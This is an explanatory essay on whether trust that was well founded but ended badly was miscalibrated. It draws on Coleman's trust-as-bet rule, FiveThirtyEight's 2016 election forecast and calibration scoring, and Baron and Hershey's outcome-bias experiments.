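# When well-founded trust in a system ends badly: was the trust miscalibrated?

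## The question and the terms it needs

People have calibrated trust in a system when their trust matches what the system can do. Someone who knows that a weather service is right about rain four times in five, and plans accordingly, trusts it about as much as its record warrants, but will still sometimes get caught in the rain. The stakes are usually low, but sometimes a person or an organisation assesses a source of advice correctly, relies on it for good reasons, and gets a wrong output in the one case that mattered. Forecasters, doctors, engineers and courts all face this situation, and they disagree about whether the trust was miscalibrated or the outcome was just bad luck.

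Much of the disagreement comes from two ways of judging a decision. Process evaluation means judging it by the information, reasoning and options available when someone made it, while outcome evaluation means judging it by what happened afterwards. The two usually lead to the same judgement, because good decisions tend to produce good results, but they lead to different judgements when well-founded trust ends badly.

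### A tool that is right 95 times in 100

Suppose a tool answers a certain kind of question and is right 95 times out of 100. A user gains 10 units by following a right answer and loses 100 by following a wrong one. Ignoring the tool brings no gain or loss, and the user can't check an answer before acting on it.

Write p for the probability that the answer is right, G for the gain and L for the loss. Following the tool brings G with probability p and costs L with probability 1 − p, so on average it yields pG − (1 − p)L. Following beats ignoring when that average is above zero:

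pG > (1 − p)L, which is the same as p/(1 − p) > L/G.

Solving for p gives a threshold of L/(L + G), here 100/110, or about 0.909, and the tool's 0.95 is above it. Over 100 uses, the 95 right answers gain 950 and the five wrong ones lose 500, for a net gain of 450, or 4.5 per use. The margin is smaller than "right 95 times in 100" suggests, because a tool that was right 90 times in 100 would gain 900 and lose 1,000.

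The rule comes from the sociologist James Coleman's *Foundations of social theory* (1990), which has a chapter on relations of trust. The economist Harvey James restates it in the form above in *On the Reliability of Trusting* (2001). Coleman had worked it out earlier, in *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, an essay for the 1981/82 yearbook of the Wissenschaftskolleg in Berlin that starts with a banking story. On a Friday afternoon a Norwegian shipowner telephones the London merchant bank Hambros. A shipyard in Amsterdam will not release his ship without £200,000 in cash, and he needs the money within half an hour. The manager arranges it by telex in a few minutes, with no contract and no signature. He knows exactly what the bank could lose, but less exactly what it could gain in future business from the shipowner. He is least sure whether the man will repay, and he describes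 the choice as the banker's usual gamble.

Coleman argued that a person deciding whether to trust weighs the possible loss, the possible gain and the chance of winning, p, exactly as a bettor does. The rule holds for someone who neither likes nor dislikes risk for its own sake. It also explains why trustors look for information. They want to move their estimate of p as far as they can from the point where the decision could go either way.

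Harvey James had two complaints about the model that bear on the tool. The first is that it includes no alternative to trust, such as monitoring or insurance, so anyone who declines to trust leaves the game. The second is that it takes p as given, with no account of how the trustor arrives at it. The first complaint doesn't affect the example, which assumes that the user cannot check. The second is harder to set aside, because most real disputes about misplaced trust are about where p came from.

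Suppose the user followed the tool on one of its five errors and lost 100. What, if anything, was wrong with trusting it? The user had the right figure and applied the right rule. Nothing distinguished this answer from the other 99, and ignoring the tool every time would have given up 450 over the hundred uses. But anyone who had refused to follow the tool that day, even for a silly reason, would be better off.

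### Trust, reliance and assessment

The trustor is the person or organisation that decides whether to rely on a system or on another person. Reliance means acting on the system's output, and it differs from trust, which is something the trustor feels. A clerk may doubt a piece of software but follow it anyway because the office requires it. An assessment is the trustor's estimate of how often, and in which kinds of cases, the system is right.

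In the example, the assessment is 0.95 and the reliance is the act of following the answer. The stakes determine whether that assessment justifies relying on the tool. If the loss rises from 100 to 300, the threshold rises to 300/310, about 0.968, so the same user with the same opinion of the tool should no longer rely on it. Whether a trustor relies on a system is therefore poor evidence of how much they trust it, unless one also knows what they stood to win and lose.

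In John Lee and Katrina See's work on automation, calibrated trust is trust that matches the system's capabilities. Trust is miscalibrated when it is higher or lower than those capabilities justify. Forecasters use "calibrated" differently, to describe forecasts whose stated probabilities match frequencies, so that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. A forecaster can be well calibrated in this sense while the public trusts the forecaster far too much or too little.

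Many philosophers would object to speaking of trust in a tool. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* surveys their reasons. For Annette Baier, trusting people means relying on their goodwill. For Katherine Hawley, it means relying on them to meet a commitment, which is why a broken promise can warrant feeling betrayed but a collapsing shelf cannot. Karen Jones held that people can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, though she allowed that an agent might be artificial. Paul Faulkner is more permissive and distinguishes affective trust, which carries a normative expectation that the other party ought to prove dependable, from predictive trust, which is reliance together with a belief that things will go as expected. When predictive trust fails, it is appropriate to feel disappointed but not betrayed. The question about the tool requires only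 predictive trust.

The difference may matter for Coleman's rule as well. In *Trust, risk and betrayal*, Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004) tested whether trusting a stranger is the same as taking a risky bet. They compared a trust game with a gamble of the same structure and asked participants for the lowest probability of a good result that they would accept in each. Any difference between the two answers would measure how much the chance of betrayal changes the probability people require. Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2011) report that general attitudes to risk cannot explain what trustors do in such games. If betrayal is what the bet omits, the bet should describe reliance on a tool better than it describes trust in a stranger.

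J. Adam Carter's philosophical account of trust, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also presents, covers trust that is sound and still fails. Carter treats trusting as a performance, like an archer's shot. Trust is successful if the trustee does what the trustor relied on them to do, competent if it comes from a reliable disposition to trust successfully, and apt if it succeeds because it was competent. Someone who trusts an ordinarily reliable person and loses by a fluke has trusted competently but unsuccessfully. These terms describe the user of the tool well enough, but they leave open how far an unsuccessful performance counts against the performer.

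### Good decisions and bad results

Decisions and results can each be good or bad, which gives four combinations. The statistician Mark Otto names them in his Amstat News column *Winning Isn’t the Only Thing* (2026). The column borrows partly from poker, where judging a decision by how it turned out is called "resulting". Here are his four names applied to the tool. The bad decision is to follow a second tool, which the user knows is right only 80 times in 100; at the same stakes, it loses 12 per use on average.

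| | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| **Good decision** | Deserved win: the user follows the 95% tool and gains 10 | Bad beat: the user follows the 95% tool and loses 100 |
| **Bad decision** | Dumb luck: the user follows the 80% tool and gains 10 | Just deserts: the user follows the 80% tool and loses 100 |

Otto writes that people instinctively compare the columns, while a decision analyst compares the rows. He thinks dumb luck does the most damage, because it rewards a flawed process before anyone notices the flaw. He also likens the decider to a one-step-ahead forecast, which uses only the data up to the present. A later critic has something like a smoothed curve, fitted to the whole series, on which a sudden jump looks foreseeable. Psychologists call the corresponding error hindsight bias. Once people know a result, they overestimate how probable it looked beforehand.

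Sorting a real decision into a row can be difficult, because the table presupposes a standard for good decisions without supplying one. Otto's example is the management of duck hunting in the United States. In a dry year with few ducks, the model that guided the hunting rules unexpectedly prescribed another liberal season, partly because managers would learn a lot from a heavy harvest in a poor year. The technical team adopted the prescription, but the regulatory teams then held back from using their full seasons. Amstat News leaves open whether this was a deserved win or dumb luck, since the technical team perhaps ought to have understood the prediction better before deferring to it.

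### An old distinction

The distinction between the quality of a decision and its result is at least as old as Herodotus (*Histories* 7.10). Xerxes, king of Persia, is planning to invade Greece, and his uncle Artabanus advises him to wait and think. Artabanus argues that good counsel is "no less good, though it has been defeated by fortune", and that a man who plans badly and gets lucky has still planned badly. He applies the same principle in arguing against the invasion. Xerxes' father Darius had once marched against the Scythians over a bridge across the Ister, the modern Danube, and left Ionian allies to guard it. The Scythians begged the Ionians to destroy the bridge, but Histiaeus of Miletus talked the others out of it, and the army got home. Artabanus counts this as a warning although the bridge survived, because the whole power of Persia had come to depend on one man. Yet he closes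 by offering to let the result decide, proposing that he and Mardonius, who favours the war, each stake his own life and his sons' lives on how the expedition ends.

In 1662 Antoine Arnauld and Pierre Nicole, two theologians of the Port-Royal abbey in France, published a logic textbook. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Port Royal Logic* calls it in many ways the most widely read text in formal logic between Aristotle and the end of the nineteenth century. Arnauld and Nicole complain that people censure an agent who acted as wisely as anyone could have, given what was foreseeable, and that "they fail to discriminate between fortune and wisdom". In the last chapter of the *Logic*, they argue that to decide what to do, one must weigh the good and the evil together with the probability of each. In one of their examples, ten players stake a crown apiece and one takes the pot. The game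 is fair because each player can win nine crowns or lose one, and is nine times as likely to lose. In Coleman's notation p is 0.1, G is 9 and L is 1, and both sides of his inequality equal 0.9. Arnauld and Nicole also mock a princess who attended to the size of a harm and neglected its likelihood. She had heard of people crushed by a falling roof and would not enter any house until someone had inspected the roofs.

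By the twentieth century the point had become routine among decision analysts. Ward Edwards wrote in 1984 that every real decision is made under uncertainty and is therefore a bet, so its evaluation must depend "on the stakes and the odds, not on the outcome". According to Baron and Hershey (1988), he called this a very familiar elementary point. Their paper, *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, named the habit of rating a decision lower because of a result that gives no information about what the decider knew.

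### Three meanings of a correct assessment

Edwards's advice requires the odds, and a trustor can be right about the odds in more than one sense.

An assessment may be correct because it equals the tool's true reliability. For example, the tool is right in 95 of 100 cases over the long run, and the user believes that it is. The user then learns nothing new about the tool's reliability from an error. Baron and Hershey compare this to drawing from a deck of cards. Someone who knows the deck is ordinary, and who puts each card back after drawing it, learns nothing about the deck from a black card.

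Users seldom know the true rate, however, so an assessment can also be correct in the sense of being the best estimate the evidence allowed. Suppose the user tried the tool on 100 past cases and it got 95 right. The natural estimate is 0.95. But a tool whose true rate is 0.90, just under the threshold, would get 95 or more right in such a trial about 6% of the time. A user who relied on the tool after that trial would be reasoning properly from the evidence, but would trust the tool more than its true rate warranted and lose 1 per use on average. When the true rate is unknown, an error is some evidence about it, but a single error is weak evidence. It moves the record from 95 right in 100 to 95 in 101, or 0.941. It would take five errors in a row to pull the record below 0.909.

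Finally, a tool's overall accuracy can differ from its accuracy on the kind of question at hand. Suppose 90 of the hundred questions are routine and ten are unusual, and the tool gets 89 of the routine ones and six of the unusual ones right. The total is still 95. The user gains 790 on the routine questions but loses 340 on the unusual ones, an average loss of 34 per unusual question. If the harmful error was on one of the unusual questions, then 0.95 was the wrong number for that question, and a user who could recognise such questions would have done better to follow the tool only on the routine ones. If nothing distinguished the unusual questions beforehand, 0.95 was still the only figure the user could act on.

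Arnauld and Nicole also considered this problem. They suppose that 999 of a thousand contracts signed by two notaries are not backdated, so a reader who knows nothing more about a particular contract should believe its date. If the notaries have a bad reputation, that alone would not prove the contract false. But if the supposed lender of 20,000 crowns also had less than a hundred in cash at the time, the reader should conclude that someone falsified the contract. They write that general truths which fail on particular occasions are among the chief sources of human error.

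Whether the trust was miscalibrated may therefore depend, even for a single error, on which sense of "correct" the judge uses. The last sense also has its own difficulty, because it relies on a reference class, the group of similar cases from which one takes a reliability figure. A critic can always narrow that class from all questions to unusual ones, then to unusual ones of a certain type, and finally to this single question, on which the tool's success rate was zero. A correct assessment would then require foreseeing the result, and process evaluation would have become outcome evaluation. A critic who wants to stop earlier might count only the features that the trustor could have observed. But a reader of the contract could have learned that the lender's purse was empty only by checking, and how much a trustor should check depends on how much effort checking takes.

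## An election forecast that favoured the loser

On the morning of the US presidential election of 8 November 2016, the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight gave Hillary Clinton a 71.4% chance of winning and Donald Trump 28.6%. The figures appear in *Nate Silver wasn’t wrong*, a blog post named after the site's founder. Readers had reasons to rely on the site, whose forecasts for 2008 and 2012 had been a well-publicised success. Trump won, so anyone who had relied on the 2016 figures to plan for a Clinton presidency now had the wrong plans.

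The tool that is right 95 times in 100 gives only an answer, so its user has to supply the probability that the answer is right. FiveThirtyEight published a probability, so a reader had to judge whether outcomes it gave a 71.4% chance happen about that often. Suppose a company prepares only for a Clinton presidency, and gains 10 if she wins but loses 20 if she doesn't. At 71.4%, the plan gains 1.4 on average. If the possible loss is 30, it loses 1.4 on average. At 99%, the plan still gains on average even if the possible loss is 900.

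### Why the forecasters disagreed

The New York Times gave Clinton a 91% chance of winning, the Huffington Post 98% and the Princeton Election Consortium 99%, according to *Rethinking probabilistic prediction in the wake of the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (Crane and Martin, 2017).

The forecasters all used much the same polls. Two days before the vote, Sam Wang, co-founder of the Princeton Election Consortium, defended a 98 to 99% chance of a Clinton win. In *All estimates point toward HRC>50% probability. What determines the exact number?*, Wang (2016) put Clinton 2.6 points ahead on the state polls and wrote that a defeat would be "a giant surprise". On election night he conceded, in the Consortium's *Looking ahead*, that he had underestimated the correlated error, the amount by which the polls all miss in the same direction, by a factor of five. In a later Consortium post, he explained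 that he had allowed less than one point for it, while FiveThirtyEight's uncertainty corresponded to about four.

The forecast depends heavily on that allowance. In a simplified calculation where the error in a 2.6-point lead follows a bell curve, the leader wins about 74% of the time if the standard deviation is four points and more than 99% of the time if it is one point. Votamatic (2016), a rival forecasting site, likewise observed that FiveThirtyEight's model allowed for more error in the polls but did not estimate higher support for Trump from them.

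### What people said against the forecast

Few commentators drew such distinctions after the vote. Quanta Magazine (2016) wrote the next day that Trump had made a mockery of the modellers. A review on the London School of Economics blog (LSE, 2016) noted that every poll aggregator had given Clinton at least a 70% chance of winning, and said they were all far off. Significance's *Forecast error* (2016) included a measure that gives a forecast 1 for picking the winner and 0 otherwise, so a 71% chance for Clinton and a 99% chance both score 0.

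Crane and Martin think that an analysis must be judged before anyone knows the result, so they did not ask which forecasts were right. They complained that FiveThirtyEight gave readers no rule for turning its numbers into a prediction. On 24 October, with Clinton at 83 to 85%, Silver wrote that she would "probably" win, and on election day, at 72%, that she would "most likely" win. They also complained that he published a single figure that did not reflect his uncertainty, although he had acknowledged in October that different assumptions would push her chances to anywhere between 90% and 99.8%. Both complaints concern process and would have been just as fair if Clinton had won.

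Readers may also have taken the 71% as more certain than it was. *Is there a middle ground in communicating uncertainty in election forecasts?* (2020), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, cites research suggesting that stating a probability of winning may itself lead people to trust forecasts too much. A reader who took "71%" to mean "Clinton will win" trusted the forecast too much, even if the number was right.

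### Calibration belongs to a set of forecasts

In 2019 FiveThirtyEight reviewed its own record in "When We Say 70 Percent, It Really Means 70 Percent". It found that events it had given about a 70% chance had happened about 70% of the time. The review used two measures, calibration and skill, according to a Physics Forums thread, *FiveThirtyEight Assess their Accuracy*.

RotoValue's *Reviewing the FiveThirtyEight 2018 Election Forecasts*, an outside tally, counted upsets in that year's congressional and state races. In races that "leaned" to one side, the three versions of FiveThirtyEight's model implied that favourites would lose 31 to 34% of the time, but they lost only 13 to 23%. In one version, there were seven upsets in 30 races, where the model implied about ten. If anything, the forecasts understated the favourites' chances, but the samples are small and races held on the same day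 are not independent.

Both reviews need many forecasts because calibration is defined over a set of forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated if, among the events given each probability, the share that happened equals that probability. With only one forecast, that share must be 0 or 1, so a forecast of 71.4% cannot meet the definition whoever wins. It therefore makes no sense to call it calibrated or miscalibrated on its own.

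Here are 100 invented events, which two forecasters sort into the same three groups. One of them is careful and the other is bold.

| Careful forecast | Bold forecast | Events | Happened | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| 70% | 90% | 40 | 28 | 70% |
| 90% | 99% | 20 | 18 | 90% |

The careful forecaster is perfectly calibrated, even though 12 of the 40 events given a 70% chance did not happen. If all 40 had happened, the forecasts in that row would have been too low. Someone who relied on one of those 12 forecasts was in the same position as FiveThirtyEight's reader, and the table gives no evidence that they trusted the forecaster too much.

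The classic treatment is *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), by the statistician A. P. Dawid. His main example is a weather forecaster who states a probability of rain every day and learns each result before making the next forecast. A critic may test this forecaster on any selection of days, comparing the average forecast with the frequency of rain, but must decide whether to include each day before knowing whether it rained. Otherwise the critic could choose only dry days and fail any forecaster who ever gave rain a chance. People who judge FiveThirtyEight by 2016 alone, because its favourite lost that year, break this rule. A critic who decided in 2015 to judge the site by the next presidential election would have followed the rule, but would have had only one election to test it on.

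Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster, one whose probabilities obey the laws of probability, must be certain of passing every such test in the long run. This troubled him, because real forecasters are rarely well calibrated and ought to have doubts. He recommended that forecasters treat their own probabilities like a computer system's, and revise or drop them if their record is poor. Joseph Kadane replied in the same journal that no finite run of results settles what happens in the long run, and that Dawid was vague about how much evidence should persuade a forecaster. Oakes (1985) showed that for any forecasting rule there is a possible sequence of outcomes whose frequencies don't match its forecasts. A reader therefore has to check a forecaster's record, because a sound method doesn't guarantee calibration.

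### The Brier score

Calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. Half the events in the table happened, so a third forecaster could have said 50% every time and been perfectly calibrated. Dawid mentions a weather forecaster who always gives the long-term frequency of rain. Similarly, someone who gives each of the 68 teams in a basketball tournament a 1/68 chance of winning is calibrated, but the forecast doesn't distinguish strong teams from weak ones.

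The Brier score penalises this. It is the average of (f − o)², where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. *Election forecast performance* (2016) works an example: a forecaster who gives Clinton 87% in a state scores 0.017 if she wins it and 0.757 if she loses. The score splits into three parts. Write b for the base rate, the share of all the events that happened, and take each average over all the events:

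Brier score = average of (f − h)² − average of (h − b)² + b(1 − b)

The average of (f − h)² measures miscalibration and is zero for a calibrated forecaster. The average of (h − b)², called resolution, measures how well the forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones. The remaining term, b(1 − b), depends only on the events and is 0.25 in the table.

| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Resolution | Brier score |
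|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0 | 0.112 | 0.138 |
| Bold | 0.021 | 0.112 | 0.159 |
| Always 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.250 |

The bold forecaster is miscalibrated but still scores far better than the one who always says 50%. A reader who knew the bold forecaster's record could correct the forecasts by reading "90%" as 70%, and the reader's trust would then be calibrated even though the forecasts were not. Dawid reports that this kind of correction is commonly suggested.

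Constant forecasts also tend to fail Dawid's tests on selected days. If rain comes in spells, a forecaster who always states the base rate will match the overall frequency of rain, but the forecasts will be too low after rainy days and too high after dry ones.

### What one result can still show

A single result can help a reader choose between two forecasters, though it can't show whether either is calibrated. FiveThirtyEight gave Trump's victory a probability of 0.286 and the Consortium gave it 0.01, so the result was about 29 times as probable under FiveThirtyEight's forecast. A reader who had found the two models equally credible should now favour FiveThirtyEight by about 29 to 1, and one who had favoured the Consortium by 9 to 1 should now favour FiveThirtyEight by about 3 to 1. For the presidency alone, the Brier scores are 0.51 for FiveThirtyEight and 0.98 for the Consortium.

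Novak (2016) made this comparison in *Be Wrong the Right Number of Times*, a post on a company's data-science blog, and got odds of 18 to 1 because he took FiveThirtyEight's figure for Trump as 18%. He also compared the forecasters by how many states each had called wrongly. Treating the states as independent, he found odds of only a little better than 3 to 1.

The result is evidence about how good the Consortium's model was, so lowering one's opinion of the Consortium because of it isn't outcome bias. It is also much stronger evidence than a Clinton victory would have been, which would have moved the odds towards the Consortium by a factor of only 0.99/0.714, or about 1.4. With these same forecasts, the favourite would have to win eleven elections to outweigh one upset. A forecaster who overstates the favourite's chances can therefore look slightly better than a careful rival for decades.

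The comparison favours whoever gave the actual outcome the highest probability, whatever their reasons. A crank who gave Trump 99% because of a dream would beat FiveThirtyEight by about 3.5 to 1. The comparison therefore also needs to account for how credible each rival was beforehand. Nautilus' *How to Improve Political Forecasts* illustrates this with coins. Any particular sequence of 20 flips of a fair coin has a probability of about one in a million, but 20 heads in a row is suspicious because it suggests that the coin is biased or two-headed. An unlikely result counts against a forecaster only to the extent that a credible rival gave it a higher probability.

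A forecast of certainty is the exception. If a forecaster gives an event a 100% chance and it doesn't happen, no other forecast in the record can make up for the error, because the forecaster gave the actual result a probability of zero. The logarithmic score, which grades forecasts by the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, makes the penalty for this infinite. BuzzFeed News' *Grading The 2016 Election Forecasts* (2016) had to deal with this problem when it scored state forecasts, some of which were listed at 0%, and counted each zero as one in 10,000 to allow for rounding.

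### Fifty states are not fifty tests

The state results seem to provide a larger sample from one election. BuzzFeed News found that FiveThirtyEight had the best Brier score across the states, but that Wang called more of them correctly than any other forecaster it examined (46 and the District of Columbia), despite being far too confident about the presidency. Unlike a count of correct calls, the Brier score takes into account whether a favourite was given a 51% or a 99% chance.

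Forecasts for different states tend to be wrong in the same direction. Chance's *Epic Fail?* notes that FiveThirtyEight gave Trump a 23.0% chance of winning Pennsylvania and a 16.5% chance of winning Wisconsin. If the two results were independent, he would have a 3.8% chance of winning both. That chance would rise to 16.5% if he won Pennsylvania whenever he won Wisconsin.

Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, worked out what this does to the evidence. Suppose a forecaster calls N states in each of T elections, any two calls in the same election have correlation ρ, and each call has variance σ². The variance of the forecaster's measured accuracy is then

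σ²(1 − ρ)/(NT) + σ²ρ/T

Adding states reduces only the term of the variance that contains N. With one election, 51 contests and a correlation of 0.5, the variance is about 0.51σ², so the 51 contests provide about as much information as two independent ones.

Grimmer and colleagues also asked how long it would take to tell forecasters apart. FiveThirtyEight picked the winner in three of four elections. A forecaster with that success rate would need 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of a better record than a pundit who flips a coin. If the favourite's true chance of winning is always 89%, a forecaster who says 89% would need 2,588 years to reliably outscore one who says 85%.

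A single night could produce odds of 29 to 1 because the rival forecasts were so far apart. Forecasts of 89% and 85% are much closer, so a win for the favourite supports 89% over 85% by a factor of only 1.05, and a loss supports 85% over 89% by a factor of 1.36. One election can therefore be strong evidence against an extreme forecast while barely helping to choose between two sensible ones. The 2016 result gave readers good reason to doubt the 99% forecast, but no way to tell whether FiveThirtyEight should have said 65% or 80%.

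### Whether a 71% forecast is empty

The popular objection is that no result could have proved Silver wrong, so his forecast tells us nothing. MPR News' *Nate Silver does a victory lap* (2016) complained that he had also forecast a World Series win for the Chicago Cubs and, by the same theory, would not have been wrong if Cleveland had won.

No single result can refute a forecast of 71%, but a series of results can count heavily against a forecaster's probabilities. If a forecaster gives 70% to each of 40 independent events and only 20 happen, the probability of so few is below 1%. Kadane's reply to Dawid implies that even this is not strictly a refutation, but if forecasts had to be strictly refutable, we would have to rule out every probability between 0 and 1, including the doctor's and the insurer's. Each result also affects the forecaster's score. FiveThirtyEight's Brier score for the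 presidency, where lower is better, was 0.51 when Clinton lost and would have been 0.08 if she had won.

The complaint does apply more to verbal forecasts than to numerical ones. "Probably" is consistent with almost any record, since nobody has said how often a probable event should fail to happen. The same complaint was made in 2024, when Silver put the race at exactly 50-50 and a critic wrote that the forecasters had given up. *No, an election forecast that's 50-50 is not "giving up"* (2025) answers that bookmakers set even odds as their best estimate whenever two teams look evenly matched.

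Crane and Martin accept part of the objection. They think only small probabilities can guide action, so a forecaster should rule out a candidate whose chance is below some threshold, such as 5%, and otherwise name nobody. By this rule, FiveThirtyEight and the New York Times would have left both candidates in and made no error, while the Huffington Post and the Consortium would have wrongly ruled Trump out. The rule makes single forecasts testable, but it discards information that people can use. The company that stands to gain 10 or lose 20 should prepare for a Clinton win if her chance is 71%, but not if it is 55%. Under this rule, it would hear "too close to call" in both cases.

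### Events with no series behind them

A harder objection is that even if calibration is a property of a set, it is unclear which set a presidential election belongs to. The 2016 election can't be rerun, and as Crane and Martin point out, the 72% they cite is the share of simulated elections that Clinton won in Silver's model, not a frequency of real events.

In Dawid's view, the events need not resemble one another. His definition groups events by the probability the forecaster gave them and doesn't require repeated trials under constant conditions. He also doubted that anyone could identify a class of days identical in every relevant respect, or that forecasters would agree on one. A single test can therefore include all of FiveThirtyEight's 70% forecasts, including those for both basketball and the Senate.

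That makes the test possible, but it doesn't show that the result carries over to presidential elections. Good forecasts of thousands of basketball games could hide bad forecasts of a few elections. Grimmer and colleagues doubt that skill at forecasting sports or congressional races transfers, because presidential elections pose problems of their own. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, caution that the usual ways of splitting the Brier score suit repeated forecasts of one kind of event, such as rain, and do not extend easily to a mix of topics. Gelman, Hullman and colleagues (2020), in *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts*, add that when calibration is this hard to check, incentives may shape how much uncertainty forecasters report.

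For an event like this, Crane and Martin recommend that forecasters show how much the forecast depends on the model. In their example, a poll of 1,000 people finds 475 for Clinton, 425 for Trump and 100 who do not respond. Leaving out the 100 gives Trump a 43% chance under their formula for turning polls into probabilities. Assigning all of them to Clinton gives him 32%, and assigning all of them to Trump gives him 56%. The range reflects the forecaster's uncertainty about the people who did not respond, which a single percentage does not convey.

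A reader in 2016 could not have checked whether presidential candidates given a 71% chance win 71% of the time, but could have looked at how far polls had missed in earlier elections. The 71% and 99% forecasts differed mainly in how large a miss they allowed for. But Wang told the New York Times afterwards that the state polls had been off in a way not seen in previous presidential elections. Crane and Martin did not accept this as an excuse, because they thought it was the forecaster's job to judge how far the data could mislead.

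## A risky operation judged after the patient dies

Baron and Hershey stated the odds in their 1988 paper, so readers couldn't argue about whether the number was right, as they can with a 71% election forecast. In their main example, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead. In one version of the story the operation succeeds, and in the other the man dies.

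On these figures the decision looks reasonable. Assuming for simplicity that the patient would otherwise die at the expected age, he has ten more years without the operation, all of them in pain. With it he has a 92% chance of fifteen years free of pain and an 8% chance of none, which averages 13.8 years. In Coleman's terms the gain is five years and the loss is ten, so the operation is worth the risk if the chance of surviving it is above 10/15, or about 67%. A patient who badly wanted to avoid an early death might still refuse. Baron and Hershey chose 8% because a pilot study suggested that it would make the decision look difficult. But a reader who thinks the physician chose wrongly should think so whether the patient lives or dies.

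### One decision with two endings

In Experiment 1, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 to 3. A rating of 3 meant the decision was clearly correct and its opposite inexcusable, 0 meant the two were equally good, and −3 meant the decision was incorrect and inexcusable. The students were told to rate the quality of the thinking. Fourteen of the cases formed seven pairs, and the two cases in each pair differed only in the result.

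| Decision | Made by | Rating after success | Rating after failure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart operation | Physician | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.90 |
| Heart operation | Patient | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Liver operation | Physician | 0.45 | −0.30 | 0.75 |
| Liver operation | Patient | 1.05 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Ordering a worthless test | Physician | 1.15 | 1.20 | −0.05 |
| Choosing between two equally good tests (disease A found) | Physician | −0.07 | −1.30 | 1.23 |
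| Choosing between two equally good tests (disease B found) | Physician | −0.22 | −1.35 | 1.13 |

The differences average 0.70. Each student rated both versions of every decision, spaced well apart in the questionnaire. They rated the success higher in 44% of the pairs, the failure higher in 9%, and the two equally in 46%. Many said they remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, which would make the effect smaller.

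Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether they ought to take the outcome into account. Seven said no and one was unsure. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had rated the successes higher on average, by between 0.29 and 1.43 points.

### Tests, gambles and a mystery deck

In Experiment 2, 41 people rated similar decisions on a scale from −30 to 30. Good results raised the ratings by about 5 points for physicians' decisions to operate, 4 for patients' decisions and 3.5 for decisions about testing. Baron and Hershey suspected that a death draws attention to the arguments against operating, so they also asked how much each argument mattered. The answers fitted this explanation for physicians' decisions to operate, but not for the other decisions.

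One of the testing cases involved a woman with a 5% chance of cancer, who had agreed with her physician to treat it at once only if the chance reached 20%. An X-ray would detect 80% of cancers but give a false alarm in 20% of women without one. A positive result would raise her chance of cancer only to about 17%, so the X-ray could not change her treatment and the physician was right to skip it. Participants rated skipping it at −1.0 if she turned out to be healthy and −9.3 if she had cancer. They rated ordering it at 16.8 and 11.2, respectively. Whether she had cancer affected their ratings, but they made a larger mistake in rating the useless X-ray above skipping it.

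Experiment 3 used gambles for money, settled by a fair roulette wheel, so that participants could not suspect the decider of knowing more than they did. In one, a man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. The 40 participants rated his choice of the gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. If he took the $200 instead, they rated that choice at 15.1 when the gamble would have lost but only 9.3 when it would have won, so they were marking him down for the result of an option he had rejected.

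In Experiment 4, hospital staff carried out the procedure, so the result could not reflect the physician's surgical skill. Baron and Hershey also told participants that nobody could have discovered more relevant information. They counted only the ratings of people who agreed that outcomes should not matter. Those people still rated the decisions 2.9 points higher after a good result, and rated the physician's future competence 3.4 points higher on a scale where 100 meant the most competent physician in the country. One participant who thought outcomes should count wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions".

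In Experiment 5, 111 students in Baron's class on thinking and decision making imagined a partner who chose decks of cards for both of them. A red card would win each of them $20. One deck was an ordinary deck, half red, and the other was a "mystery deck" of unknown composition. Each participant read about a partner who won twice or lost twice, then said whether they would let the partner make the next choices. When the partner started with the mystery deck and won, 13 participants became more willing and one became less willing. When the partner started with it and lost, three became more willing and 12 became less willing. Yet the losing partner had decided better, because both partners switched to the ordinary deck for their second choice, and switching makes more sense after a black card from the mystery deck than after a red one.

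The last two experiments measured trust as well as opinions about a decision. Predicting the physician's competence is an assessment, and letting the partner choose is reliance. If participants' opinion of the physician matched the evidence before the operation, the death gave them no reason to lower it. Those who lowered it anyway ended up trusting the physician too little, so here outcome bias made well-calibrated trust miscalibrated.

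### A larger sample and a panel of specialists

Twenty students are a small sample, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people recruited online. The researchers registered their predictions in advance. Each participant read only one version and had to state correctly what percentage of patients die from the operation before rating the decision.

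Ratings of the physician's decision averaged 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death. Ratings of the patient's own decision averaged 1.76 and 0.90, so both averages were above zero even after a death. The standardised effect size, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual ratings, was 1.10 for the physician and 0.77 for the patient. The corresponding figures for the original 1988 study are 0.53 and 0.21, but Aiyer and colleagues warn against comparing the two sets directly because the same people rated both versions in that study. Ratings also varied more after a death, with a standard deviation of 1.55 for the physician's decision, compared with 0.84 after a success.

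The new participants mostly thought that outcomes should count. Their average answer was above 4 on a scale where 5 meant "definitely yes", and only 44 said that outcomes should not count. Those 44 still gave higher ratings after success, 1.71 against 0.96. Most people in the replication were therefore not violating a principle they held, although they answered this question after rating the decision and some may have been defending their ratings. The case for calling the effect a bias rests on the argument that a death adds nothing to what the physician knew, regardless of how many people agree that outcomes shouldn't count.

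Neither study included a version without an ending, so neither can tell us whether a death lowers the rating or a success raises it.

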